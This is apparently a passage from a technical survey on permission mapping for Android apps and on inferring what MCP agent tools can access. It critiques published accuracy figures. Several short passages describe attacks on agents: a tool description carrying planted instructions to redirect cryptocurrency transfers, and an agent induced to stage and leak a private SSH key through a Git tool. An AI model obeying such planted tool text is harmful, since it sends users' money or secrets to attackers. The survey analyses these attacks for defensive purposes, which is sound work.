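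Bamboo also examined 2.3 times as many functions as Arcade for Android 7, and listed twice as many. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but argue that they aimed to find as many valid mappings as possible. The counts don't show whether the additional mappings are valid. A map can easily grow by listing the same function under several classes, as PScout's did with its 32,304 mappings. Bamboo may have the same problem because it searches private functions and helper classes as well as services.

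The comparison with Arcade on Android 6 is more informative. Bamboo's list includes 929 of the 1,198 functions in Arcade's map, or 78%, and misses 269. Dawoud and Bugiel found that only about 3% of the Arcade entries they compared were incorrect, so most of the 269 are probably real gaps in Bamboo's map. Bamboo also lists 1,305 functions that Arcade doesn't. Only 343 functions were in Dynamo's map but not Arcade's, so at least 962 of the 1,305 are in neither. Some may be discoveries, and others may be false mappings or different names for functions that Arcade and Dynamo already list.

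Google's own annotations in the Android 15 source code mark 1,076 functions as needing a permission. The published totals imply that Bamboo found 1,063 of them, or 99%, but the model reads source code, so its input probably included many of the annotations. Its 78% overlap with Arcade is a better guide to how it performs on code without annotations.

Bamboo may also have missed some permission requirements in Android 15. Its count of mappings fell from 4,576 in Android 10 to about 3,265 in Android 15, while the number of functions that Google had annotated rose from 698 to 1,076. The sharpest drop was in the package that contains Android's system services, from 956 mappings in Android 14 to 96 in Android 15. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a reorganization of the code. Android is unlikely to have removed nine-tenths of the permission requirements from its central services in one release,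 and the count would also drop if Bamboo missed some of the reorganized code.

The testing phase could resolve much of this uncertainty, since an error message naming a permission is good evidence that the function requires it. But it checks only the functions the model has already selected, so it can't find the ones the model missed. It also can't confirm the cases Dawoud and Bugiel found, in which Android returns less data or stops without an error.

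### Maps fall behind Android

Google releases a new version of Android about once a year, and most of the maps cover versions that were several years old when later researchers used them.

| Tool | Android versions in its main published results | Work for one version |
|---|---|---|
| Stowaway (2011) | 2.2 | Extensive manual testing |
| PScout (2012) | 2.2 to 4.0 | 33 hours for Android 4.0 |
| Axplorer (2016) | 4.1 to 5.1 | 14 to 126 hours |
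| Arcade (2018) | 6.0 to 7.1 | About half an hour |
| NatiDroid (2021) | 7.0 to 8.1 | About 47 minutes |
| Dynamo (2021) | 6 and 10 | Two to four weeks on several devices |
| Bamboo (2025) | 6, 7, 10 and 15 | About 25 hours and $50 for the model's analysis |

Maps go out of date partly because other researchers often can't run the tools that produce them. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since Arcade needs only half an hour. Li and colleagues wanted to compare NatiDroid with Axplorer and Arcade on Android 8, but the developers of those two tools had published only their maps, the newest of which covered Android 7.1. Android 11 was already out by then. Dawoud and Bugiel couldn't examine the causes of some of Arcade's errors because they didn't have the tool. They released the code for their own tool, Dynamo, and Hu and colleagues released Bamboo's.

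Even with access to the code, static tools need maintenance. They contain rules for how Android's programmers write services, messages and checks, and someone has to revise those rules when the programmers change their habits. Hu and colleagues argue that a language model depends less on such rules, but Bamboo's sudden drop on Android 15 suggests that it may need maintenance too.

Dynamo found security checks in 1,294 functions in Android 6 and 2,537 in Android 10. The Android 6 map would therefore miss at least 1,243 of the Android 10 functions, or 49%, even if every function on the older list still existed. The number rose partly because Dynamo tested more functions in Android 10.

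## 2011 to 2025: Reflection and other calls that app analysis cannot resolve

An analysis with a perfect permission map can still report false over-privilege if it misses functions that the app calls. A missed call doesn't cause this error if the analysis finds another call in the app that needs the same permission. The main causes of missed calls are reflection, code that the app loads while running, and code written in C or C++.

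### Names in the code and names in a setting

An app can open the camera through reflection like this:

```java
Class<?> c = Class.forName("android.hardware.Camera");
Method m = c.getMethod("open");
Object camera = m.invoke(null);
```

The first line looks up a class by its name, the second finds the class's open() function, and the third calls it. A tool that lists only direct calls records a call to invoke(), which needs no permission of its own, so it never looks up Camera.open() in the map.

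String tracking solves this by following text through the program. The tool works out that c holds the class android.hardware.Camera and that m holds that class's open() function. It can then look up Camera.open() and find that the app needs the CAMERA permission. This still works if the program builds the name from constant pieces, such as "op" + "en".

Now suppose that the class name comes from a setting:

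```java
String name = settings.getProperty("camera.class");
Class<?> c = Class.forName(name);
Method m = c.getMethod("open");
Object camera = m.invoke(null);
```

When an app uses reflection to call open() on a class named in its settings, an analysis tool can trace the name to the settings but may not find its value, which can be stored outside the app's code and changed later. The tool can then establish only that the app calls a function named open() in some class. An analyst who ignores the call may wrongly report that the app doesn't need the CAMERA permission. An analyst who counts the permissions for every class with an open() function may include some that the app never uses, and so miss real over-privilege. The same problem arises when an agent tool picks a function by a name in the agent's request.

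*Taming Reflection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a real app, RemoteKeyboard, that reads the name of a class from a file called telnetd.properties, so the app's code alone doesn't show which class it will use.

Stowaway tracked text through each function and up to two calls beyond it. Felt and colleagues also gave it a list of the objects that getSystemService returns for different names. It still could not resolve calls when an app stored a function object in a hash table, or looped over several functions and tested each one to decide which to call.

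### How reflection affected Stowaway's results

Of the 900 apps in the larger survey, 545 (61%) used reflection to call API functions. Stowaway's string tracking fully resolved the calls in 59% of those apps. Felt and colleagues dealt with another 117 apps by dismissing calls to the app's own classes and by working out the reflection in 21 popular libraries by hand. That left 105 apps with unresolved calls.

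| Reflection in the app | Apps | Flagged as over-privileged |
|---|---|---|
| Some calls unresolved | 105 | 56 (53%) |
| All calls resolved or dismissed | 440 | 151 (34%) |
| None | 355 | 109 (31%) |

Using reflection doesn't by itself seem to be associated with more warnings, since the difference between 34% and 31% is small enough to be chance. Chance can't explain the jump to 53%.

Felt and colleagues suspected a mix of false warnings and real mistakes by the developers of complicated apps. Four of the 40 apps they checked by hand had unresolved reflection, and they didn't think it had caused any false warnings in those four. When they later looked at more apps, they found several false warnings caused by unresolved reflection.

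The effect on the overall count was small. If Stowaway had flagged the 105 apps at the 34% rate, it would have flagged about 36 of them instead of 56. The 20 extra apps are about 2% of the 900, so even if all 20 were false alarms, roughly a third of the apps would still look over-privileged.

### Why apps use reflection

Most of the reasons apps use reflection are ordinary. Felt and colleagues found apps using it to turn stored JSON and XML data into objects, to call hidden Android functions, and to handle classes whose names had changed between Android versions. *DroidRA* (Li, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2016) describes a game that looks up Android's text-to-speech class by name. If the phone's version of Android doesn't have that class, the game catches the error and keeps running. Some developers also move an app's core code into a separate library and load it through reflection, to make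 the app harder to copy or to deliver features that users pay for separately.

Li, Bissyandé and colleagues found reflective calls in 438 of 500 apps (88%), and in 76% after excluding 12 common advertising libraries. These figures are higher than Stowaway's 61% partly because the researchers counted more kinds of call. The most frequent call was getName, which only returns the name of a class. Method.invoke, which calls a function, appeared in 223 of the apps (45%).

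Reflection is much rarer in the framework than in apps. Backes and colleagues counted 89 calls to Java's reflection package in the framework code of Android 4.1.1 and 118 in Android 5.1, many of them in utility or debugging classes. Only one class that apps could reach used reflection, and Google later removed the function that used it. By a broader count, the average app with reflection in the *DroidRA* sample had 138 reflective calls. Reflection therefore causes few errors in the map, and researchers who check a map against the framework's code won't learn how often reflection makes app analysis fail.

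Li, Bissyandé and colleagues reviewed about 90 papers on static analysis of Android apps and found that over 90% of them did not handle reflection.

### Adding direct calls beside the reflective ones

DroidRA, the tool that the 2016 paper introduced, resolves reflective calls and writes the answers into a copy of the app, where other analysis tools can use them. For the camera example with the constant name, the result would look roughly like this:

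```java
Object camera = m.invoke(null);
if (check())
    camera = Camera.open();
```

When the app runs, check() always returns false, so the app behaves as it did before. Static tools can't analyze the code of check(), so they have to treat both results as possible and include Camera.open() in the call graph.

DroidRA finds a call's target by tracking the class name and the function name as a pair. If one branch of an app chooses Camera and open(), and another chooses Clock and read(), DroidRA finds only those two targets. Tracking the names separately would also give Camera.read() and Clock.open(), which the app never calls.

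The 2016 version of DroidRA resolved 81% of the reflective calls it reached in its 500 apps. Sun and colleagues improved it and tried both versions on 1,000 newer apps from Google Play. The new version resolved 11,646 of 13,073 calls (89%), while the old one resolved 78%. Part of the gain came from calls where DroidRA could determine the class and the argument types but not the function's name. For these, the new version searches the class for functions that fit and reports every match.

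The 89% leaves out 152 apps DroidRA couldn't analyze and calls it never reached. Some of its answers were also wrong. In ten apps Sun and colleagues checked by hand, DroidRA reached 437 calls, resolved 369, and got 345 right, which is 79% of those it reached. Nine of the ten apps had at least one unresolved call. For permission analysis, the share of apps with an unresolved call matters more than the rate per call, because a single missed call can cause a false warning.

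Resolving more calls doesn't necessarily reveal more permissions. In one app, DroidRA's additions produced 14,664 new edges in a call graph built with class hierarchy analysis, the method PScout used. Sixteen of those edges led to functions that need a permission according to PScout's map. With Spark, a more precise analysis, the same additions produced 257 new edges, none to such a function. The 16 may therefore lie on impossible paths like those that gave PScout false mappings, although Spark can also miss real calls.

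DroidRA can't resolve names that come from settings or users, and it only partly handles objects stored in arrays. It also ignores native code, JavaScript and code that runs in several threads. *Ripple* (2016) describes a tool for cases where static analysis can't follow some of the data that determines a reflective call. The tool found reflective targets in 17 popular apps with few false results. It also helped FlowDroid, which traces private data through apps, find hundreds of leaks that FlowDroid would otherwise have missed.

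### Recording code as it runs

When an app runs, every reflective call it makes resolves to a specific target, so a tool can record the target instead of inferring it. Solanki and colleagues suggest running an app to discover what it can do, then using static analysis to apply those findings to many apps.

DINA combines static analysis with running the app. Sun and colleagues compared it with DroidRA on ten open-source apps, and DINA resolved the RemoteKeyboard call that DroidRA could not. But DINA resolved only 36 targets overall, compared with DroidRA's 45, because its automatic tester didn't reach all the code. A recorded target is also correct only for the settings on the test device, since another user's telnetd.properties file may name a different class.

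*DexLego* (Ning and Zhang, 2018) rebuilds an app from the code that runs, so that ordinary static tools can analyze it. It uses a modified version of Android to record each instruction just before the phone executes it, then packs the recorded instructions into a new app file. In that file, each reflective call becomes a direct call to the function that ran. If the app changes its own code between one pass and the next, DexLego keeps both versions as separate branches.

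Ning and Zhang tested this on 134 small apps, 111 of which leaked private data. They wrote 15 of the apps themselves, mostly to include tricks that existing tools handled badly.

| Analysis tool | Leaky apps found: original, then rebuilt | False alarms: original, then rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid | 81, then 95 | 10, then 4 |
| DroidSafe | 95, then 105 | 12, then 7 |
| HornDroid | 98, then 106 | 9, then 4 |

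There were fewer false alarms because code that never ran in the test was no longer in the app. But that code may still run for a user. One test app leaked data only on tablets, and DexLego missed the leak because the test device was a phone.

DexLego can resolve every reflective call that runs, so its main limit is how much of an app it can run. In five open-source apps, an automatic tester called Sapienz executed only 32% of the instructions. Ning and Zhang then raised the figure to 82% by overriding branch conditions to force the apps down untried branches. Forcing a branch can also run code under conditions that could never occur, which brings back some of the impossible paths of static analysis. Such a path could make an unneeded permission request look justified.

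### Code that an app loads later

Java programs can load additional classes while running, and they usually call the new code through reflection. Sometimes the extra code is already in the app's package as a separate file. Li, Bissyandé and colleagues found such files in 348 of 1,000 malicious apps. DroidRA searches the package for them, opening archives inside other archives, and adds any code it finds to the analysis. It can't do this if the file is encrypted or the app downloads it after installation.

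Sun and colleagues assume that most loadable code comes with the package, and point out that Google Play forbids apps to update their own code except through Google's update system. That rule doesn't apply to apps from other markets, and it doesn't make downloading code technically impossible. When an app downloads code, the developer can change that code after an analyst has finished, so a correct list of needed permissions can become wrong without the installed package changing.

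*Android of Theseus* (Mineau, 2025) presents a tool that collects this code while the app runs. Android passes the code, whatever its source, to one of two internal functions before using it. The tool intercepts both functions and saves a copy of the code. It also records the target of each reflective call and the call's location in the app. Afterwards, it adds the saved code to the app and replaces the reflective calls with direct ones. Because the same line may call a different function next time, each replacement first checks the target and falls back on the original reflective call if the target is new.

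Only 888 of the 4,957 apps (18%) displayed a screen on the emulated phone, but Mineau recorded reflection in 3,948 apps and code loading in 598. Apps that displayed a screen loaded code more often than those that started without displaying one (18% compared with 11%), so better testing would probably have found more code loading.

Of the 639 files of loaded code the tool collected, 626 contained advertising libraries from Facebook or Google, or code from AppsFlyer, which tracks advertising results. Mineau had expected malware to load code for spying on users, but only about 5% of the sample was malware. An advertising library has the same permissions as the app that contains it. If only the part of the library that loads later uses the phone's location, an analysis of the installed package will report the location permission as unneeded.

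These early results include an example of a patched call but no overall resolution rate. Kaufmann (2026) used the same approach in *Towards Enhanced Android Third Party Library Detection* to capture code missing from the installed package. That prototype worked on a demonstration app and on Adobe Acrobat Reader, but two apps are too few to show how well it would work on apps in general.

Some developers conceal their code to prevent copying or to hide malicious behavior. Packers encrypt an app's real code and leave a small program to decrypt and load it. A static tool can analyze only the small program, so it could report most of the app's permissions as unneeded. FlowDroid, a static tool, found no leaks of private data in nine popular packed apps. After Ning and Zhang ran each app for five minutes and rebuilt it with DexLego, FlowDroid found two to 14 leaks in each.

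Packers can also interfere with tools that run apps. *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* (2025) reports that some packers detect and block Frida, the toolkit that Mineau and Kaufmann used. Even when unpacking succeeds, the recovered code is often incomplete.

### Native code inside apps

In 2011, Felt and colleagues wrote that an app's native code couldn't call Android's system functions directly and had to go through Java functions in the same app. Because Stowaway didn't remove unused Java code, it could find the permissions those Java functions needed without analyzing the native code.

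A more precise tool may do worse when native code calls Java functions. DroidRA starts from the functions that Android calls in an app, follows the calls from there, and leaves out anything it can't reach. This correctly excluded an unused function in the app VimTouch. But if only native code calls a Java function, DroidRA can't detect that call and may leave out the function even though the app uses it.

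In newer versions of Android, native code can bypass Java and call the functions that PSGen maps. An analyst with that map still has to find the calls in the native code, which DroidRA and DexLego don't analyze. According to *To Unpack or Not to Unpack*, many modern apps run mostly in native code because it is faster, so even a complete copy of their Java code would leave out much of what they do.

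## 2025 to 2026: Inferring what agent tools can access from their code

Since 2025, several groups have tried to infer what MCP servers can access by analyzing their code, much as Stowaway and its successors did for Android apps. They had no permission map, because MCP servers call ordinary Python or JavaScript functions and no central system checks named permissions. Each group therefore created its own list of resources and its own method for linking code to them.

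### Matching calls against a list

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,562 MCP applications from MCP Market, an online directory. It searches their code for calls to a list of functions grouped by the resource they use. For example, open() is under files, connect() under network, subprocess.call() (which starts another program) under system, and malloc() under memory.

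Their program parses Python, JavaScript and Java code and compares each call with the list. If a syntax error prevents parsing, it searches the text for patterns instead. It skips installed third-party libraries.

| Resource | Applications that call a listed function | Share of 2,562 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | 1,237 | 48% |
| File | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

Skipping dependencies saves a lot of work, but many servers do most of their work through libraries. Consider a tool that deletes a repository on GitHub, a site for storing code:

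```python
from github import Github
Github(token).get_repo(name).delete()
```

The library sends the deletion request over the network, but the tool's own code doesn't call a network function. A list of basic functions will miss this access unless it also includes the library's functions. This error resembles a missing mapping in an Android permission map.

Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular applications use dangerous functions more aggressively, because those with ten or fewer GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls". But the totals for all the star ranges add up to 2,562, the number of applications in the sample, so the 1,837 must be the number of applications with ten or fewer stars. Dividing each group's use of dangerous functions by its number of applications gives a different result.

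| GitHub stars | Applications | Network | System | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| More than 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular applications are more likely to use system and file functions, perhaps because they contain more code. An application is counted if there is a single match anywhere in its code, whichever tool uses that code. Li and colleagues examined three applications closely but didn't measure how often the matches were right or how many calls the matching missed.

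*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) combines a similar search with tests of running servers. Its tool, mcp-sec-audit, uses a file of rules to link text in the code to capabilities. For example, subprocess.run indicates that a server can execute commands. The tool can also run a server in an isolated container, send it hostile inputs, and record which files, programs and network connections it uses.

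They tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The search flagged both of the Python servers and none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't yet read JavaScript. When the servers ran, the tool flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from a misleading name to outdated packages. The monitor may have recorded what any JavaScript server does when it starts. The test included no harmless servers for comparison, so it can't rule this out.

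### AgentBound writes a manifest

AgentBound, the framework by Bühler and colleagues, uses a language model to read a server's code, as Bamboo does for Android. The model writes a manifest of the capabilities the server needs, and a container then blocks access to everything else.

To decide which capabilities to include, Bühler and colleagues took 16 uses of AI agents, including education, robotics and medical diagnosis, from 11 papers. They broke each use down into actions and matched every action to the closest Android permission. For example, retrieving a web page corresponds to INTERNET.

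They then compared the list with the macOS permission system, because most MCP servers run on desktop computers. They dropped permissions for phone hardware, such as BODY_SENSORS, and merged precise and approximate location. They also added access to the clipboard, other running programs, and environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords or access keys. The final list has 18 capabilities.

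GPT-5 mini reads each server's code and documentation five times. Each time, it drafts a manifest with a short description of the server, its capabilities, and a reason for each one. GPT-5, which can go back to the code, then merges the five drafts into a final manifest. The software rejects any draft that gives no reason for a capability or names one that isn't on the list.

The drafts differ because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. For manifests that developers later accepted, the drafts typically had the same capabilities as the final version or more, so merging mostly removed capabilities the servers didn't need.

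AgentBound also ignores dependency files, but a language model may infer network use from the name of a well-known library. Of the manifests for 296 popular servers, 83% list outgoing network access, 80% reading environment variables, 74% reading files and 49% writing files. Only 54% of the applications with more than 100 stars in Li and colleagues' sample called a listed network function. The samples differ, but such a large gap suggests that the function list missed many connections made through libraries.

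### Enforcing the manifest

AgentBound runs each server in a Docker container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. The server starts with no access. The manifest limits what access it can get, and the user approves the details, such as which folder the server may read or which website it may contact. AgentBound then makes only the approved folders and environment variables available in the container and sets a firewall to block any network traffic that isn't approved.

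This stopped the fake Google Maps server described earlier from contacting its hidden address, because the user had approved only Google's. It also kept a test server from reading and sending out the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers.

AgentBound doesn't stop attacks that use approved access. In one test, the description of a tool for telling the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool. AgentBound couldn't prevent this because the transfer went through a permitted connection. It also couldn't stop an attacker from inserting commands into a database query, because the server involved needed database access to work.

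So far, AgentBound enforces detailed limits only for files, environment variables and the network. Limiting access to some other resources, including the camera and location, would require additional software. The container added at most a few hundred milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation afterward.

### The false phone permissions

Bühler and colleagues also had the model write manifests using Android's full list of permissions. A few included permissions such as READ_SMS, CAMERA and ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION, even though the servers ran on desktop computers.

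The servers controlled a phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a program that sends commands from a computer to a connected phone. They needed to run a command on the computer, not use a camera or read text messages there. Bühler and colleagues therefore counted the phone permissions as false and assigned the capability for executing system commands instead.

That is the right answer for a container that controls access to the computer. But someone deciding whether to approve a call learns more from "reads text messages" than from "executes commands", which would also describe a server that erases the phone.

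Bühler and colleagues take the comparison with Android's list as evidence that their own list covers everything real servers need. But the software accepted only capabilities on the list it was using, so a capability missing from both lists could not appear in the results.

### What "80.9% accurate" means

Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and asked whether the capabilities were correct and complete. About 71 never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it when the results were published.

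The reported accuracy of 80.9% comes from 17 acceptances among the 21 developers who reached a decision. With so few answers, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%, even if those who replied were typical. Counting the four open discussions as not accepted would lower the rate to 68%.

Bühler and colleagues report a recall of 100%, meaning that the manifests include every needed capability, because no developer pointed out a missing one. Some developers may have checked only briefly, though. One wrote "It's accurate, thanks", which doesn't show whether the developer looked for omissions.

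A more careful check did find omissions. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the 96 servers whose developers had received manifests, taking 24 each and working from the code and documentation. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones exactly for 28 of the 48 servers (58%), and most differences were capabilities the model had left out. Only one person examined each server, so the comparison doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

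### Easy negatives and a puzzling recall

Bühler and colleagues compared yes-or-no answers for 17 capabilities on each of the 48 servers, or 816 answers in total. The generated and handwritten manifests agreed on 787, an accuracy of 96.4%. Of the 29 differences, 23 were omissions and six were additions.

(They don't explain why they counted 17 capabilities when their list has 18. They do mention that some systems may treat writing and deleting files as one capability. Merging those two would hide a distinction that matters for a consequence class.)

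The accuracy is high partly because many of the answers are easy. Few servers use a microphone, Bluetooth or the user's location, and a correct "no" counts as much as a correct "yes". A program could score well without reading any code by giving every server the same manifest, one that lists network access, environment variables and reading files. Based on the shares for the 296 servers, it would make about 1.1 mistakes per server on the four most common capabilities. With 17 answers per server, its accuracy would be around 93%, or slightly lower after counting mistakes on the rarer capabilities.

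Precision and recall avoid this problem because they ignore correct negatives. Precision is the share of listed capabilities that the server really needs. If TP is the number of capabilities that appear in both the generated and the handwritten manifests, then:

precision = TP / (TP + 6)

recall = TP / (TP + 23)

There were more omissions than additions, so recall must be lower than precision, however many true positives there were. But Bühler and colleagues report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96. That precision would require about 94 true positives, while that recall would require about 552, or more than 11 capabilities per server. They may have averaged the results in another way or reversed the two kinds of error, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

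Recall can still be roughly estimated. Servers in the larger sample have, on average, 2.9 of the four most common capabilities, so the average handwritten manifest probably lists three or four capabilities in total. With 23 omissions, recall would then be between 84% and 88%, meaning the model would have missed roughly one needed capability in seven.

In AgentBound, such an omission usually becomes obvious, as an undeclared permission does in Android, because the container blocks the server from doing something it needs to do. If a host used the manifest only to choose a consequence class, the omission would cause no failure, and the tool could remain under-labeled.

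### Which files a tool should be able to reach

A capability such as "read files" covers both a tool that can read one project folder and a tool that can read every password file on the computer. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to infer which files each tool should be able to reach, then tested whether an attacker could make the tool disclose other files.

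They cataloged 21,097 servers from nine registries, but only 4,806 passed the first stage, which required running open-source servers locally. A language model classified each server's purpose and judged from its tool descriptions whether it handled files. It judged that 787 of the 4,806 servers (16.4%) handled files, though it had not classified them as file servers.

The 787 servers may not all have had excessive access, since a note-taking server, for example, may have a good reason to save files. Huang and colleagues call the mismatch a coarse screening signal. They had no independent labels to measure its accuracy against.

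Their tool, MCP-FSD, then examines individual tools. Write E(t, a) for the files that tool t reads or writes when it receives arguments a. The tool's reach includes every file that an attacker could make it use by influencing those arguments:

Reach(t) = ⋃ E(t, a), for all a that an attacker can influence

A tool's access is too broad when Reach(t) ⊄ B(t), where B(t) is the set of file operations that the tool's purpose and configuration justify. B(t) corresponds to the permissions an Android app needs, but nobody has written it down, so MCP-FSD has to infer it.

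A language model drafts the boundary from the tool's description, its input fields and the folders in the server's launch settings. MCP-FSD then searches the code for other files the tool needs to run and adds them to the boundary. Finally, it separates the files the tool may change from those it may only read. Adding paths from the code prevents false warnings about libraries and settings files, but it could also make an unjustified file access look legitimate if the developer wrote the file's path into the code.

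Anthropic's Git server shows why this needs to happen tool by tool. Git is a program for tracking changes to files. The server's git_add tool marks files for inclusion in the next saved version, using these two lines:

```python
repo = git.Repo(repo_path)
repo.index.add(files)
```

The tool should accept only files in the project folder. However, its code passed the list of files to a library, GitPython, and neither checked that the files were in that folder. An attacker could therefore get the agent to add a private key from elsewhere on the computer. A second tool, git_diff_staged, would then return the key's contents. Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

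A search for basic file functions would find nothing in those two lines, because GitPython opens the file. MCP-FSD doesn't analyze library code either, but it can flag the call to GitPython and test what the call does.

It does so with three runs. The first sends the malicious request without protection and checks whether the server discloses the contents of a planted file. The second checks that the tool still handles a normal request in a sandbox that blocks access outside the inferred boundary. The third repeats the malicious request in the sandbox and checks that the file's contents no longer appear.

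The researchers confirmed 150 cases in this way. In 144 of them, a plain file path was enough to get outside the boundary. The other six required a path hidden in a valid document or other structured file. These cases are good evidence that the problem is real, but they don't show how common it is, because the researchers tested only selected candidates.

Huang and colleagues also checked the step that decides whether a tool's file access exceeds its stated purpose. On 300 tools labeled by hand, this step had a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 97.1%. But they acknowledge that they didn't measure how accurate the inferred boundaries are. If a boundary is too narrow, for example, the three runs could confirm a "violation" where the developer intended to allow the access.

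MCP-FSD mainly tests whether tools disclose files. It doesn't systematically test whether they can change or delete files outside their boundaries, although those effects may be harder to reverse.

### Comparing the description with the code

A tool's code can also do things that its description leaves out. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weather tool that also saves the user's searches and sends them to an analytics service. Their program, DCIChecker, looks for such differences in Python servers.

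DCIChecker first finds the function that implements each tool and gathers the code that function depends on. It follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive calls, such as those that delete files or send data, along with their arguments. If the program computes an argument only while running, DCIChecker inserts a placeholder.

Three levels cover most of a project's own code, because only 4.7% of the calls at the third level lead to more functions in the same project. But 43.3% lead to external libraries, which DCIChecker doesn't follow.

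A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the code with the description twice, using one prompt to check whether they are consistent and another to check whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, the model weighs both explanations in a third prompt and decides.

Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 tools that they had checked by hand.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
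| Ask whether they are consistent | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Ask whether they are inconsistent | 78.8% | 100% |
| Ask both and settle disagreements | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked to confirm that a description was consistent, the model missed more than half of the inconsistencies, even though it was given the same code. A model used to assign consequence classes could have the same problem if asked whether a tool is safe instead of whether it is dangerous.

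DCIChecker's recall is probably below 97.5% for tools in general. Shi and colleagues checked 200 tools that DCIChecker had marked as consistent and 200 it had marked as inconsistent, and found that five of the first group (2.5%) were actually inconsistent. But DCIChecker marked about 15,100 tools as consistent in the full collection. If 2.5% of those were also inconsistent, it missed nearly 380, and its recall would be about 83%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on five cases. Sampling the two groups equally doesn't affect the precision of 96%, which depends only on the tools marked as inconsistent.

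In the full collection of 19,200 tools, DCIChecker marked 1,907 (9.9%) as inconsistent. Most of these had vague, wrong or exaggerated descriptions, and 24.8% mainly had undeclared side effects. One tool was described as asking the user for approval before submitting orders to a cryptocurrency exchange, but it submitted them immediately. Another was described as running database queries "safely", but it accepted any command and saved the changes.

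Shi and colleagues' test checks a tool against its description, so a tool that deletes every file passes if its description discloses this. Huang and colleagues add that even an accurate description may not specify which files a tool should be able to access. For instance, the description of git_add mentions staging files but doesn't list the permitted folders.

### Labeling destructive tools

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to assigning consequence classes from code. It defines a tool as destructive if any call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money, or run arbitrary commands. The researchers tried both fixed rules and language models on 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry.

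The rules flag a tool if its name contains a verb such as "delete", "send" or "execute", unless the name starts with a word like "get" or "list". They also flag tools with a destructive hint, a description that warns of permanent effects, or code that asks for confirmation.

To see how much the rules missed, Yao and colleagues had language models list and label all the tools in 40 repositories. The models found 319 destructive tools, and the rules had flagged only 54 of them.

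| Result of the rules | Destructive tools | Share of 319 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the tool and flagged it | 54 | 17% |
| Found the tool but didn't flag it | 134 | 42% |
| Never found the tool | 131 | 41% |

The last group would be a problem for any automatic lookup, even one with good labels. The rules search for the usual ways of registering a tool, so they can miss tools that developers register through their own wrappers or generate from a table. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes an analyzer for MCP servers that finds tool entry points in a separate first stage.

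The middle group is weaker evidence against a lookup based on function calls, because Yao and colleagues' rules rely mainly on names and descriptions. For example, a lookup might find a delete call in a tool named "cleanup".

The language models did much better. With access to the full code, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each labeled 366 tools that the rules had flagged. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled the rest.

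Two people then labeled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five, the models over-labeled actions that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

The human reviewers found no under-labeled tools, but they had few chances to find any because the models had marked only 12 of the 60 tools as not destructive. Even with no errors among those 12, the true error rate could still be about one in five. The rules had also flagged all 60 tools, so these may have been easier to recognize than the ones the rules missed.

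Another recent tool, SCAN-MCP, automatically checks part of a language model's work. According to *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), it splits a server's code into one piece per tool, has the model summarize each piece, and checks against the source that the model has linked the tool to the right function. It also looks for risky combinations of tools. It produces candidates for a person to investigate, and analysts test only selected ones in a sandbox.

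### Access that depends on the task or the server

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions that may include code. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports that skills don't declare most of their access in a form users can inspect before installing them. A skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking, but this list doesn't cover everything the skill can do.

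*SkillScope* (2026) adds that the right amount of access depends on the user's request. It counts an action as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorize it or the task doesn't need it. Sending data to an outside service may be appropriate for one request and excessive for another, even when the skill runs the same code. Android permission mapping doesn't account for the user's request, because it compares an app's permissions with everything the app can do.

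For remote servers, whose code outsiders usually can't read, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) collected the hints of 98,291 tools in July 2026 without calling any of them. For 52.8% of the tools, the server supplied a destructive hint together with a read-only hint set to true, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. Excluding one publisher lowers the share to 26.0%.

The remaining option is to infer a label from the tool's description. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested this for one risk, that a tool will pass hidden instructions from outside content to the agent. People agreed with the predicted risk labels more often when they had read only the descriptions than after they read the source code. Average agreement after reading the code was 69.8% across 97 tools.

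## Whether permission mapping can yield consequence labels for tools

An Android permission map turns an app's calls into a set of permissions. To label an agent tool, a similar lookup would have to turn the tool's calls into a single consequence class. The obvious rule is to take the most severe class among them. Write C(t) for the set of functions that tool t can call, and K(c) for the class that a table gives to function c. If the classes run from mild to severe, the label is:

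L(t) = max K(c), for all c in C(t)

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that already rates tools in much this way. L3M runs AI agents, and its tools can reach files, the network or other programs only through a fixed set of interfaces called "effect classes". Each effect class is rated by how well L3M can undo what it does: read-only, reversible, agent-reversible (L3M can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the change) or irreversible. A tool gets the rating of the least reversible effect class it uses. L3M computes this rating itself and won't start if a tool's author claims a better one.

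L3M's list of effects is reliable because L3M won't build a tool that bypasses the interfaces. But MCP servers are ordinary programs that can call anything, so someone has to recover C(t) by analyzing the code and write the table K from scratch.
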